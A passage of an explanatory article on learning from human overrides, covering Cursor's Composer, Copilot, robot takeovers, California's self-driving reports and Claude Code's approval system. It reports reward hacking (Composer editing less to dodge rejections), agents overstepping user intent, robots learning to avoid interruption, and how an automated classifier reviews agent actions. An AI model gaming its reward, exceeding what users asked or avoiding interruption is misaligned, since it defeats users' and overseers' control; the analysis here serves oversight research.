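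One possible correction is to penalise questions. If each question received a reward of −0.15, an edit would be worth attempting whenever *p* − 0.25 was greater than −0.15, or *p* was above 10%. Too large a penalty would make Composer guess at ambiguous requests instead of asking for clarification. Cursor's developers say that they modified the reward and that the editing rate stabilised, but they haven't published the new formula.

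They also argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object when they don't get it. This is plausible for failures that users notice. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both examples it didn't. The developers noticed the decline in editing by monitoring how often Composer made edits, a separate measure from users' responses to those edits.

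Some failures also appear too late for the feedback to reflect them. Composer typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. By then, the user's acceptance of the flawed edit has already contributed to many later versions. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but more informative, because users will be judging a finished result.

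### Later versions of Composer

The technical report on Composer 2 describes more safeguards against this kind of drift. It includes a test of "eager editing", which gives the model questions that it should answer without changing any code. This checks for the opposite of the earlier fault, which was editing too little. The developers also monitor training for unexpected habits and add rewards or penalties when they find one. One such habit was leaving long passages of the model's reasoning in code comments.

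Longer tasks create another difficulty, since a rejection of the final result doesn't identify which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. The developers now insert a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model to behave at that point as if it had seen the hint. Such a hint resembles a programmer's written complaint more than a click on "reject", although the post doesn't say that the hints come from users.

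Users' behaviour has also become training data for a model with wider uses. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the company and SpaceXAI trained the model on data including trillions of tokens from Cursor about how developers work with code and agents. It does not say whether acceptances and rejections served as rewards. It also reports that an old copy of Cursor's own code accidentally got into the training data, giving the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. That set of tasks is also one of the checks on new versions of Composer, so a similar accident there could let a worse version pass.

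Less public information is available about Tab. In the forum thread *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, a reply on Cursor's behalf says that the company is still training and improving Tab but doesn't post about every step. Outsiders therefore can't trace most of Tab's updates to the user responses that produced them.

### GitHub Copilot's different reward

GitHub also found acceptance to be a poor target on its own. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first optimised Copilot's code completions for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A suggestion to close a bracket is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning then favoured long completions padded with comments, and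 the developers had to penalise unnecessary commentary.

Copilot's closest equivalent to Tab is "next edit suggestions", which GitHub launched in February 2025. GitHub first trained the model on reviewed internal code changes, but it was too cautious and often suggested nothing. Finished changes don't show intermediate or abandoned edits. The team then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained on those. Later versions added reinforcement learning, but the rewards came from a large language model that graded each suggestion against written criteria, not from users' clicks.

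GitHub compared each new release with the version then in use, in A/B tests. If the published changes are relative, multiplying them gives the change in accepted suggestions:

| 2025 release | Rate of showing suggestions | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | no change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

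The May and November results look very similar to Tab's. A company can evidently make fewer suggestions and raise its acceptance rate without training directly on acceptances and rejections, so Tab's figures alone don't show that its faster loop works better.

Users still influenced Copilot, but more slowly. The May release was a response to developers' complaints about too many suggestions. GitHub also uses the rates at which users accept and hide suggestions to decide which models to release. Over the summer it tested nearly thirty candidates and judged none of them good enough to replace the May model. So even rejections that never enter the training data can help keep a model from being released.

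Neither company's published method adapts the model to individual programmers. GitHub was exploring a version of next edit suggestions that would become more or less assertive depending on what each developer accepts, dismisses or ignores. Jackson and colleagues are considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose programmers' rejections would then have more influence on the suggestions they receive.

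## Robots and self-driving cars: takeovers as training data and as a public record

When a programmer rejects a suggestion from Cursor's Tab, the training reward reflects the rejection but not what the programmer wrote instead. A takeover of a robot provides more information, because the person does part of the task after stopping the robot and the software records each movement. Researchers have proposed several ways for a robot to learn from this record, though a designer may sometimes prefer that it learn nothing. In California, takeovers of self-driving cars also served as a public measure of how well the cars drove, until the state ended that form of reporting in April 2026.

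### Three ways to learn from one takeover

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on several tasks, including one where a robot arm has to pick up a pen and drop it in a bowl. In an invented run of this task, the gripper closes just to the right of the pen and hovers there for several seconds. A person takes over with a hand controller, moves the gripper to the left side of the pen, picks it up and gives control back. The robot then carries the pen to the bowl and drops it in.

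HG-DAgger, a method that Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a robot to copy the correction. The software saves the camera images and the person's movements during the takeover and adds them to its training examples. It then retrains the robot's control model to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. From this run, the robot would learn to go left and grasp the pen from there, copying the person's grasp even if it was clumsy. The method doesn't use the failed attempt before the takeover or the fact that the pen reached the bowl.

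RLIF, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, treats the start of a takeover as a penalty. The robot receives a reward of −1 when its actions lead to a takeover and 0 otherwise, and it learns by trial and error to avoid the penalty. From the pen run, it would learn that hovering on the right is bad. The person needs to step in at sensible moments but doesn't need to be good with the controls. However, the robot learns to avoid takeovers, not necessarily to put pens in bowls. If the supervisor steps in only when the arm stops moving, an arm that kept moving could avoid the penalty without ever picking up the pen.

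HIL-SERL, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers, combines corrections with trial and error. It stores the person's movements and the robot's own attempts, and learns from both. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the pen lands in the bowl, and the takeover itself brings no bonus or penalty. The reward's value shrinks a little with each step, so actions that lead to success sooner are worth more. At 1% per step, an action that leads to success in 20 steps is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and one that takes 60 steps is worth about 0.55. The person's grasp gets credit because it led to success, but if the robot later finds a quicker grasp from the right, it will learn to use that one instead.

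### How good are people's corrections?

These methods depend on people in different ways, so it matters when people take over and what they do next. Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for about 40,000. To judge the movements, the researchers trained a separate reference model for each task to estimate how quickly the robot could reach its goal after a movement.

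By these estimates, the person's movement was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. On average, movements during takeovers implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best available movement, compared with 1.91 times in demonstrations, where a person performs the whole task. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot away from success.

The participants weren't necessarily bad at the tasks. They had to rescue a robot from awkward positions using a hand controller and two camera views. They also often used a different approach from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either approach can work, but a robot that copies some of each may aim between them and miss. The reference model could also have undervalued sound methods that it had rarely tried, which would make people's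 corrections look worse than they were.

Timing is a separate difficulty, because participants tended to take over after the robot had made little progress for a while. Its movement just before a takeover was about as good as its movements at other times, so penalizing that last movement could penalize the wrong one, although trial-and-error learning does pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps.

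The researchers built a simple model that predicts a takeover when progress has stalled. On new data, it caught 61% of human interventions, while a model based on bad individual movements caught 45%. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, so stalled progress only partly explains when people intervene.

### Rewarding a correction without rewarding failure

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, uses human corrections as hints. The robot learns by trial and error, with a small bonus for each step that a person controls. The bonus encourages the robot to try similar movements, but the task reward can eventually outweigh it if another approach works better. As the robot improves, people take over less often, so the bonus gradually loses influence.

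The bonus might teach a robot to get stuck, because getting stuck can lead to a takeover. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's value includes the value of what usually follows. Suppose each step under human control earns a bonus of 0.5, and hovering beside the pen leads to a takeover five steps later. With the 1% shrinkage used above, the first bonus alone would add 0.5 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.48, to the value of hovering.

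Q-OIL avoids this by training two *critics*, models that estimate the value of each action. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The second critic, which guides the robot's behaviour, learns towards the target

task reward + bonus + *γ* × (task critic's estimate for the next step),

where *γ* is 0.99 in this example. The bonus applies to the step the person controlled, but it can't spread to the steps before it, because the estimate of the future comes from the critic that never receives bonuses. Hovering therefore gains nothing. In simulations, a version with only one critic got worse as the researchers raised the bonus, while the version with two remained stable as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5.

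In another experiment, four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks. Q-OIL did better than all the existing methods. HG-DAgger learned something useful but relied too heavily on poor corrections. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. These short limits favour methods that learn quickly, so HIL-SERL might have caught up with more training.

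Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested Q-OIL on real robots. On three tasks with a single arm and one supervisor, they report success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods and almost 30% less human effort. Two harder tasks needed two arms. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts. The strongest alternative, which combines copying with trial and error but gives no bonus, never succeeded. On the second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the alternative in 30%, but each method had only ten attempts.

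The best method also depends on who makes the corrections. With a simulated perfect supervisor, most methods learned well, including those that simply copied the supervisor. Q-OIL's advantage was larger when the corrections were worse.

### When the software hands over control

In these studies, a person had to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates that decision. The software repeatedly compares the current camera images and the robot's next planned movements with stored records of successful runs. If the combination differs too much from those runs on several checks in a row, the operator takes control. The software continues to plan in the background and resumes control when its plans match the stored runs again.

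The planned movements matter because similar scenes can require different actions. For example, a gripper holding a towel may look much the same before and after a fold, so the images alone wouldn't show that the robot was about to repeat a step.

Tang and Zhi set the limits using successful demonstrations held out of training. At a rate of 5%, for example, the software would flag the least familiar-looking 5% of checks on those runs as suspect. Requiring several suspect checks in a row prevents a single odd image from triggering a handover.

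The robot then learns by copying the operator's corrections, but only from runs that ended in success. This would still include slow or awkward corrections that happened to work, which seem to be common in the Q-OIL data.

In experiments on nine real-world tasks, Tang and Zhi report that targeted corrections improved their robots with substantially less operator time than collecting more full demonstrations. They also report that the robots succeeded more often, and operators spent less time at the controls, than when people chose when to intervene.

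Corrections could save operator time by skipping the steps that the robot can already do. Suppose folding a towel takes 60 seconds, and the robot has trouble only with the last 10. Ten full demonstrations would take ten minutes of operator time, while ten corrections would take 100 seconds. But the measure includes only time at the controls, not any time the operator spends waiting for a handover.

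These handovers are also weaker evidence of human disagreement than an ordinary override, because nobody has judged the robot to be wrong. The same robot would hand over more often with a stricter limit.

### When a robot should not learn from an interruption

People also interrupt robots for reasons unrelated to how well the robots work. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to fetch more. Fetching is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it often rains, and on half of the trips a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, even though it did nothing wrong and its designers still want it to fetch boxes.

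An agent is *safely interruptible*, roughly, if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. Designers might want this for convenience, and also for safety, because a robot that associates a certain person or place with interruptions could learn to avoid that person or place and become harder to stop.

Orseau and Armstrong showed that the result depends on the learning rule. They compared *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, two standard methods that estimate the value *Q* of taking an action in a given situation. Let *r* be the immediate reward, *s*′ the next situation and *a*′ the next action. The two rules adjust their estimates towards different targets:

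- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all available actions
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action that actually follows

An interruption changes the robot's next action, but not the best action available to it. Suppose fetching a box earns 10 points, sorting indoors earns 7, an interrupted trip earns 0, half the trips are interrupted, and *γ* is 1. Sarsa averages the completed and interrupted trips, so it values going outside at 5 and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, so it values going outside at 10 and the robot keeps fetching boxes.

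Q-learning still needs enough uninterrupted trips to learn that fetching earns 10 points, so it would never learn this if a person stopped the robot every time. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

Interruptions do change what Q-learning learns if they affect the reward. Suppose the designers subtract 8 points from the step outdoors whenever an interruption follows, much as RLIF penalises the action before a takeover. Half of the trips are interrupted, so the penalty averages 4 points. Q-learning now values going outside at 10 − 4 = 6, and the robot stays in. Designers can therefore control whether takeovers affect learning, but they have to decide which ones should.

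A robot should probably learn from a takeover if the person grabbed the controls because the gripper was crushing a pen, but it shouldn't change how it handles pens if the person stopped it because a child had walked into the room. The movement data may look the same in both cases, so the software needs some record of the reason. Singh and colleagues' proposal for clinical models also depends on knowing why a doctor overrode the advice.

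### What California counted as a disengagement

In 2014, California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a **disengagement** as the deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology had failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For cars without a driver, it meant a deactivation required for safety.

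A count of disengagements under this definition differs from a count of human overrides. It includes cases where the car detected a fault and switched off its own self-driving system, even if the driver was happy to let it continue. A driver who took the wheel to park for lunch overrode the system in a loose sense, but that was not counted.

California's own descriptions of its rule on reporting disengagements are inconsistent. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the definition in the regulation. According to The Robot Report, each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement.

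The last annual figures came out on February 20, 2026. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers test miles on public roads from December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* took these figures for three companies from the state's data:

| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
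|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposed a ballot measure from Nuro's partner Uber, presented Nuro's result as evidence that Nuro's technology was unproven. Nuro's figure had also fallen from 2,044 miles the year before. The software may have gotten worse, or the company may have tested it on harder roads or told its drivers to be more cautious.

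When disengagements are rare, small differences in counting can greatly change the average miles per disengagement. If Zoox had counted ten more disengagements, its average would have dropped from about 60,700 miles to 40,500.

The reports also left out driving on private roads, simulations, testing in other states, and service under a *deployment permit*, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Its reported test miles were therefore a small share of its driving and may have involved newer software or unfamiliar areas.

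The same software might also have fewer disengagements after a company removes its test drivers, because no one is in the driver's seat to take over. The previous year's release, the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), counted 552,895 driverless test miles. The State Assembly's paper gives 4.192 million for the following year, nearly half of that year's total.

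The department said its reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Some companies had criticized them more strongly years earlier. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo denied that the figures gave relevant insight into its cars' abilities, and that the chief technology officer of Cruise, another robotaxi company, called them "woefully inadequate" for most uses. Both companies had an interest in how people judged their cars, but differences in routes and definitions do make the figures unreliable for ranking companies.

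### How easier roads can improve the figures

A company's own figures from one year to the next can be misleading for the same reasons. In an invented example, a company uses identical software for two years. Its drivers take over once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 miles on freeways. In the second year, the company moves most of its testing to freeways:

| | City miles | Freeway miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
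|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80,000 | 20,000 | 80 + 1 = 81 | 1,235 |
| Second year | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20 + 4 = 24 | 4,167 |

Miles per takeover more than triple, although the cars drive no better in the city or on the freeway. Separate rates for the two would show no change.

California's old reports didn't contain enough information to calculate disengagement rates by road type. Companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement, but they only had to report each car's total monthly mileage, not its mileage on each type of road. If disengagements on city streets fell from 80 to 20, a reader couldn't tell whether city driving had fallen just as much.

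### What replaced the reports in April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ended disengagement reporting under new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026. The department wrote in its Final Statement of Reasons that it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. It accepted the industry's argument that drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate a failure.

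The department had originally proposed to expand disengagement reporting, which the industry opposed. Commenters suggested reports of system failures instead, and the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* from December 2025 records the department's agreement. The new rules require several kinds of report:

- **System failures.** When a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the car from driving reliably, the company must report it.
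- **Immobilisations.** These occur when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and has to be retrieved or driven away by a person, who may be at the scene or working remotely.
- **Hard braking during testing.** On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, the company must report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second if the car slows by 3 metres per second or more.
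- **Miles driven and collisions.** Companies report collisions in the format that the federal government uses.

The main legal term for the first category, "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", leaves room for judgement. Suppose a car drifts towards a cyclist and the test driver takes the wheel. If a sensor had broken, the company would clearly have to report it, but if every component was working and the software misjudged the gap, the company has to decide whether the system's performance was "degraded". Two companies could reasonably decide differently, so the new counts may have some of the same problems as the old ones. Hard braking is easier to compare, because the car's instruments can measure it without anyone deciding whether a takeover was necessary.

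The new system covers more driving, because companies with deployment permits, which didn't have to report disengagements, now have to report immobilisations, system failures or both, depending on the type of vehicle. But precautionary takeovers during testing no longer have to appear in any public report. They could still be useful to the company as training data, since a careful driver may notice a problem before the software fails.

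The record also appears to have a gap. The old annual reports ended with November 2025, and monthly reporting starts on August 26, 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Many takeovers from the months between may never appear in either system.

Neither system shows whether a takeover led a company to change its software. In the new reports of system failures during testing, companies must give the date, time, location and cause, but they don't have to give the software version or describe any repair. An earlier draft would have required companies seeking to expand driverless testing to explain what they had done about the causes of hard braking. The department dropped that requirement because collecting the information would take too much manual work.

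Companies sometimes make such changes. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to the State Assembly's paper, the cars have since received an update to help them handle unlit traffic lights. The new immobilisation reports would record similar stops, including how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but the listed items do not include any update that followed.

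## Claude Code: what approvals of an AI agent's actions reveal

A coding agent can ask for permission before it acts, whereas a test driver takes over after a car has begun to do something wrong. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. In Manual mode, it stops before most of these actions so the user can approve or refuse them. A refusal is an override, and users rarely refuse. Anthropic concluded that many people were approving requests without reading them, and gave most of the reviewing to a second AI model.

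Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt, in which Claude asks to run a project's tests. The user sees a short description, the command "npm test", and four options:

- Yes
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with "npm test"
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which the second model reviews actions
- No

These prompts can appear very often. One programmer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

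### From 93% approved to 97%

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%, so the share of refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

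Claude may have made safer requests, since Anthropic released newer models in the meantime. Users may have become tired or complacent, like the clinicians who dismiss drug alerts out of habit. Or the mix of prompts may have changed, because people gave the agent different work or different people were answering.

An invented example shows why the approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose users receive 1,000 prompts and always approve 99% of the routine ones:

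| | Routine prompts | Risky prompts | Risky prompts approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 900 | 100 | 40 | 93% |
| Later, if Claude makes fewer risky requests | 970 | 30 | 12 | 97% |
| Later, if users become less careful | 900 | 100 | 80 | 97% |

The final approval rate is the same in both cases, but users approve 12 risky actions in one and 80 in the other. To distinguish between the explanations, Anthropic would need to publish approval rates for the same kinds of command over time, preferably broken down by model version and by how long each person had used the product.

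Some changes in which prompts and users were counted should have lowered the approval rate. When a user tells Claude Code to stop asking about a harmless command, later figures no longer include those easy approvals. People who disliked prompts could also switch to auto mode, and if they had been approving everything, their departure should have lowered the rate too. The rise is therefore slightly more surprising, but it still doesn't prove that people became less careful.

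Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of *plans*, the proposals Claude can write before it edits any code. Many of these rejections are probably requests for a revision, because according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the option is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. One check for fatigue among clinicians is whether they override every type of alert equally often. By that standard, Claude Code's users are still paying attention to some requests, but even users who read every command carefully might reject far more plans than commands, since a request to run the tests, for example, seldom needs revising.

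A survey by Salerno and colleagues provides more direct evidence of declining care. Of 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Most therefore described themselves as selective, which would also produce a high approval rate if most requests were routine.

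Besides refusing an action, a user can override an agent by interrupting it during a task, and an approval rate doesn't count those interruptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often.

### The planted-command experiment

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

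The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often they agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so in this experiment a person was a poor backup for the automated check.

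Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, so the later figure may include a larger share of careless testers. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

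Some testers may not have understood the commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files partly to prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that file.

The testers also had little reason to worry, since they weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could cause real damage. A programmer whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say how far the 13.6% is from the rate in ordinary use.

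Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether people who noticed one would catch a second. The results also omit how many safe commands the testers refused and how many auto mode blocked. Those counts matter because a tester who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless as a reviewer. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its account of the study doesn't include the list of commands.

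People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions. Most refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only four stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight.

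Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, and more than a third of the actions deserved scrutiny, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. The experiments also measured different things, since an unrequested phone call is not very dangerous. Still, Yan's result suggests that the 13.6% depends heavily on the prompts and setting and isn't a general measure of human attention.

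### What happens after a yes or a no

A refusal blocks one action. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user selects No without a comment, Claude Code normally stops and waits. If the user adds a comment, Claude receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues. The comment can affect later proposals in the same conversation, but it changes only the input *x* in the notation used earlier.

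A refusal may also be ambiguous. A user who stops Claude from deleting a folder might object to deleting that folder or to deleting anything at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users choose between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach.

If a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a standing rule in a settings file. This changes *s*, because Claude can then run the command without a prompt, including in future sessions in the same project. The typical prompt has no option to refuse a command permanently, so the user usually has to write a *deny rule* in the settings or refuse the command each time.

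A deny rule can change what Claude proposes. A rule against an entire tool removes that tool from the information Claude receives, so Claude stops trying to use it. Under a narrower rule, such as one against deletion commands, Claude can still propose those commands, but Claude Code blocks them. Claude Code enforces both kinds of rule outside the model, without changing its parameters.

Standing approvals can be far broader than users realise. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any command beginning with "python", which can amount to allowing almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

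Repeated approval also doesn't necessarily mean that a user wants a permanent rule; Salerno and colleagues warn that it may reflect fatigue. When Yan asked 35 other participants to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Software that turned those approvals into permanent rules would have stopped asking, even though most of them had chosen to be asked.

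A response might also enter later training. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company trains new models on data from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including their Claude Code sessions, if the user has turned on the setting that allows it. It doesn't train generative models on business customers' code or prompts unless they choose to provide them. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the data from consumer accounts may include the entire related conversation. Anthropic may separately use sessions flagged for safety review to help train the models its safety team uses.

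Neither policy specifies what happens to approvals and refusals. A comment explaining a refusal could plausibly be part of the conversation used for training, but that wouldn't show that training penalizes the refused action, as Cursor's does. Users can't tell from these policies whether refusing a deletion makes a future Claude less likely to propose one.

Refusals did influence auto mode in one documented way. While developing it, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Some came from sessions where the employee had refused the action, and others from later reviews. The developers used these cases to adjust how cautious the first stage of the automated check is. A few employees' refusals therefore helped determine which actions the check blocks, but they didn't change what Claude proposes.

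### A different reviewer

Auto mode began as an optional preview in March 2026. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required approval for every file edit and shell command. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another default. It is now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

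In auto mode, file edits within the project and actions that only read information mostly go ahead without review. A second model, a *classifier*, checks most other actions in two stages. Anthropic describes the first stage as a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons about it more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve an action.

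In the March tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases in which Claude had gone too far. Often the classifier detected the danger but mistakenly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for a person who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

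Anthropic justified the new default partly with the 97% approval rate, arguing that a rate this high suggested many users were approving actions reflexively. The company responded to the approval record by changing who reviews Claude's actions, but Claude did not necessarily learn anything from the refusals.

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code on their own computer, and Claude also tries to delete branches from a shared server. In Manual mode, the user can refuse. A model that had learned from such refusals would later respond to the same request by deleting only the local branches or asking which ones the user meant. In auto mode, Claude may propose the same deletion every time. The classifier blocks it and returns a reason, and Claude looks for another way to do the task. The user may get a similar result, but through a change in *s*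 rather than in Claude's *θ*.

There is some evidence that the new arrangement prevents harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the damage. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work. The safety systems might also flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, which would lower that mode's percentage without making it safer.

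As with hidden drug alerts, users can't refuse a dangerous action if the classifier allows it without asking them. They can still override the classifier by approving an action it has blocked. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users' responses can help Anthropic find safe actions that the classifier wrongly blocks, but Anthropic needs other evidence, such as tests and reports of damage, to find the dangerous ones it allows.

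### Approvals in other coding agents

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and has to ask before doing anything outside it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Optional automated review can replace many of these approval requests.

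*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have required a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

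The resulting approval rate of about 99% isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's 97%, because a model gave the approvals and the sandbox had already removed most routine actions. OpenAI hasn't published how often people refused the same requests. To test whether the reviewer would be convenient to use, Trębacz and colleagues checked its decisions against requests that users had approved. Such agreement is weak evidence of safety if the users were approving requests reflexively. The researchers tested safety separately on artificial cases, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of those in which the agent exceeded its instructions.

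They also found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", the same kind of broad rule that Anthropic found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity, which makes AI search and agent products, also considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several agents, for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The results suggest that people apply different standards to an agent's code and its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the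 code afterwards does not replace checking the actions. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

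## How to tell from an override log whether a system has learned

The rise in Claude Code's approval rate couldn't show whether Claude or its users had changed, and any override log has the same problem. A short formula explains why and shows what else someone would need to measure.

### What goes into an override rate

Suppose independent experts could judge every recommendation a system makes. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of the wrong ones that users override, and *f* the share of the right ones that users override. (This *f* is a number, unlike the function *f* in the earlier notation.) The override rate is then

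*o* = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term covers the errors that users catch, and the second covers the good advice they reject. The log gives only their sum, *o*.

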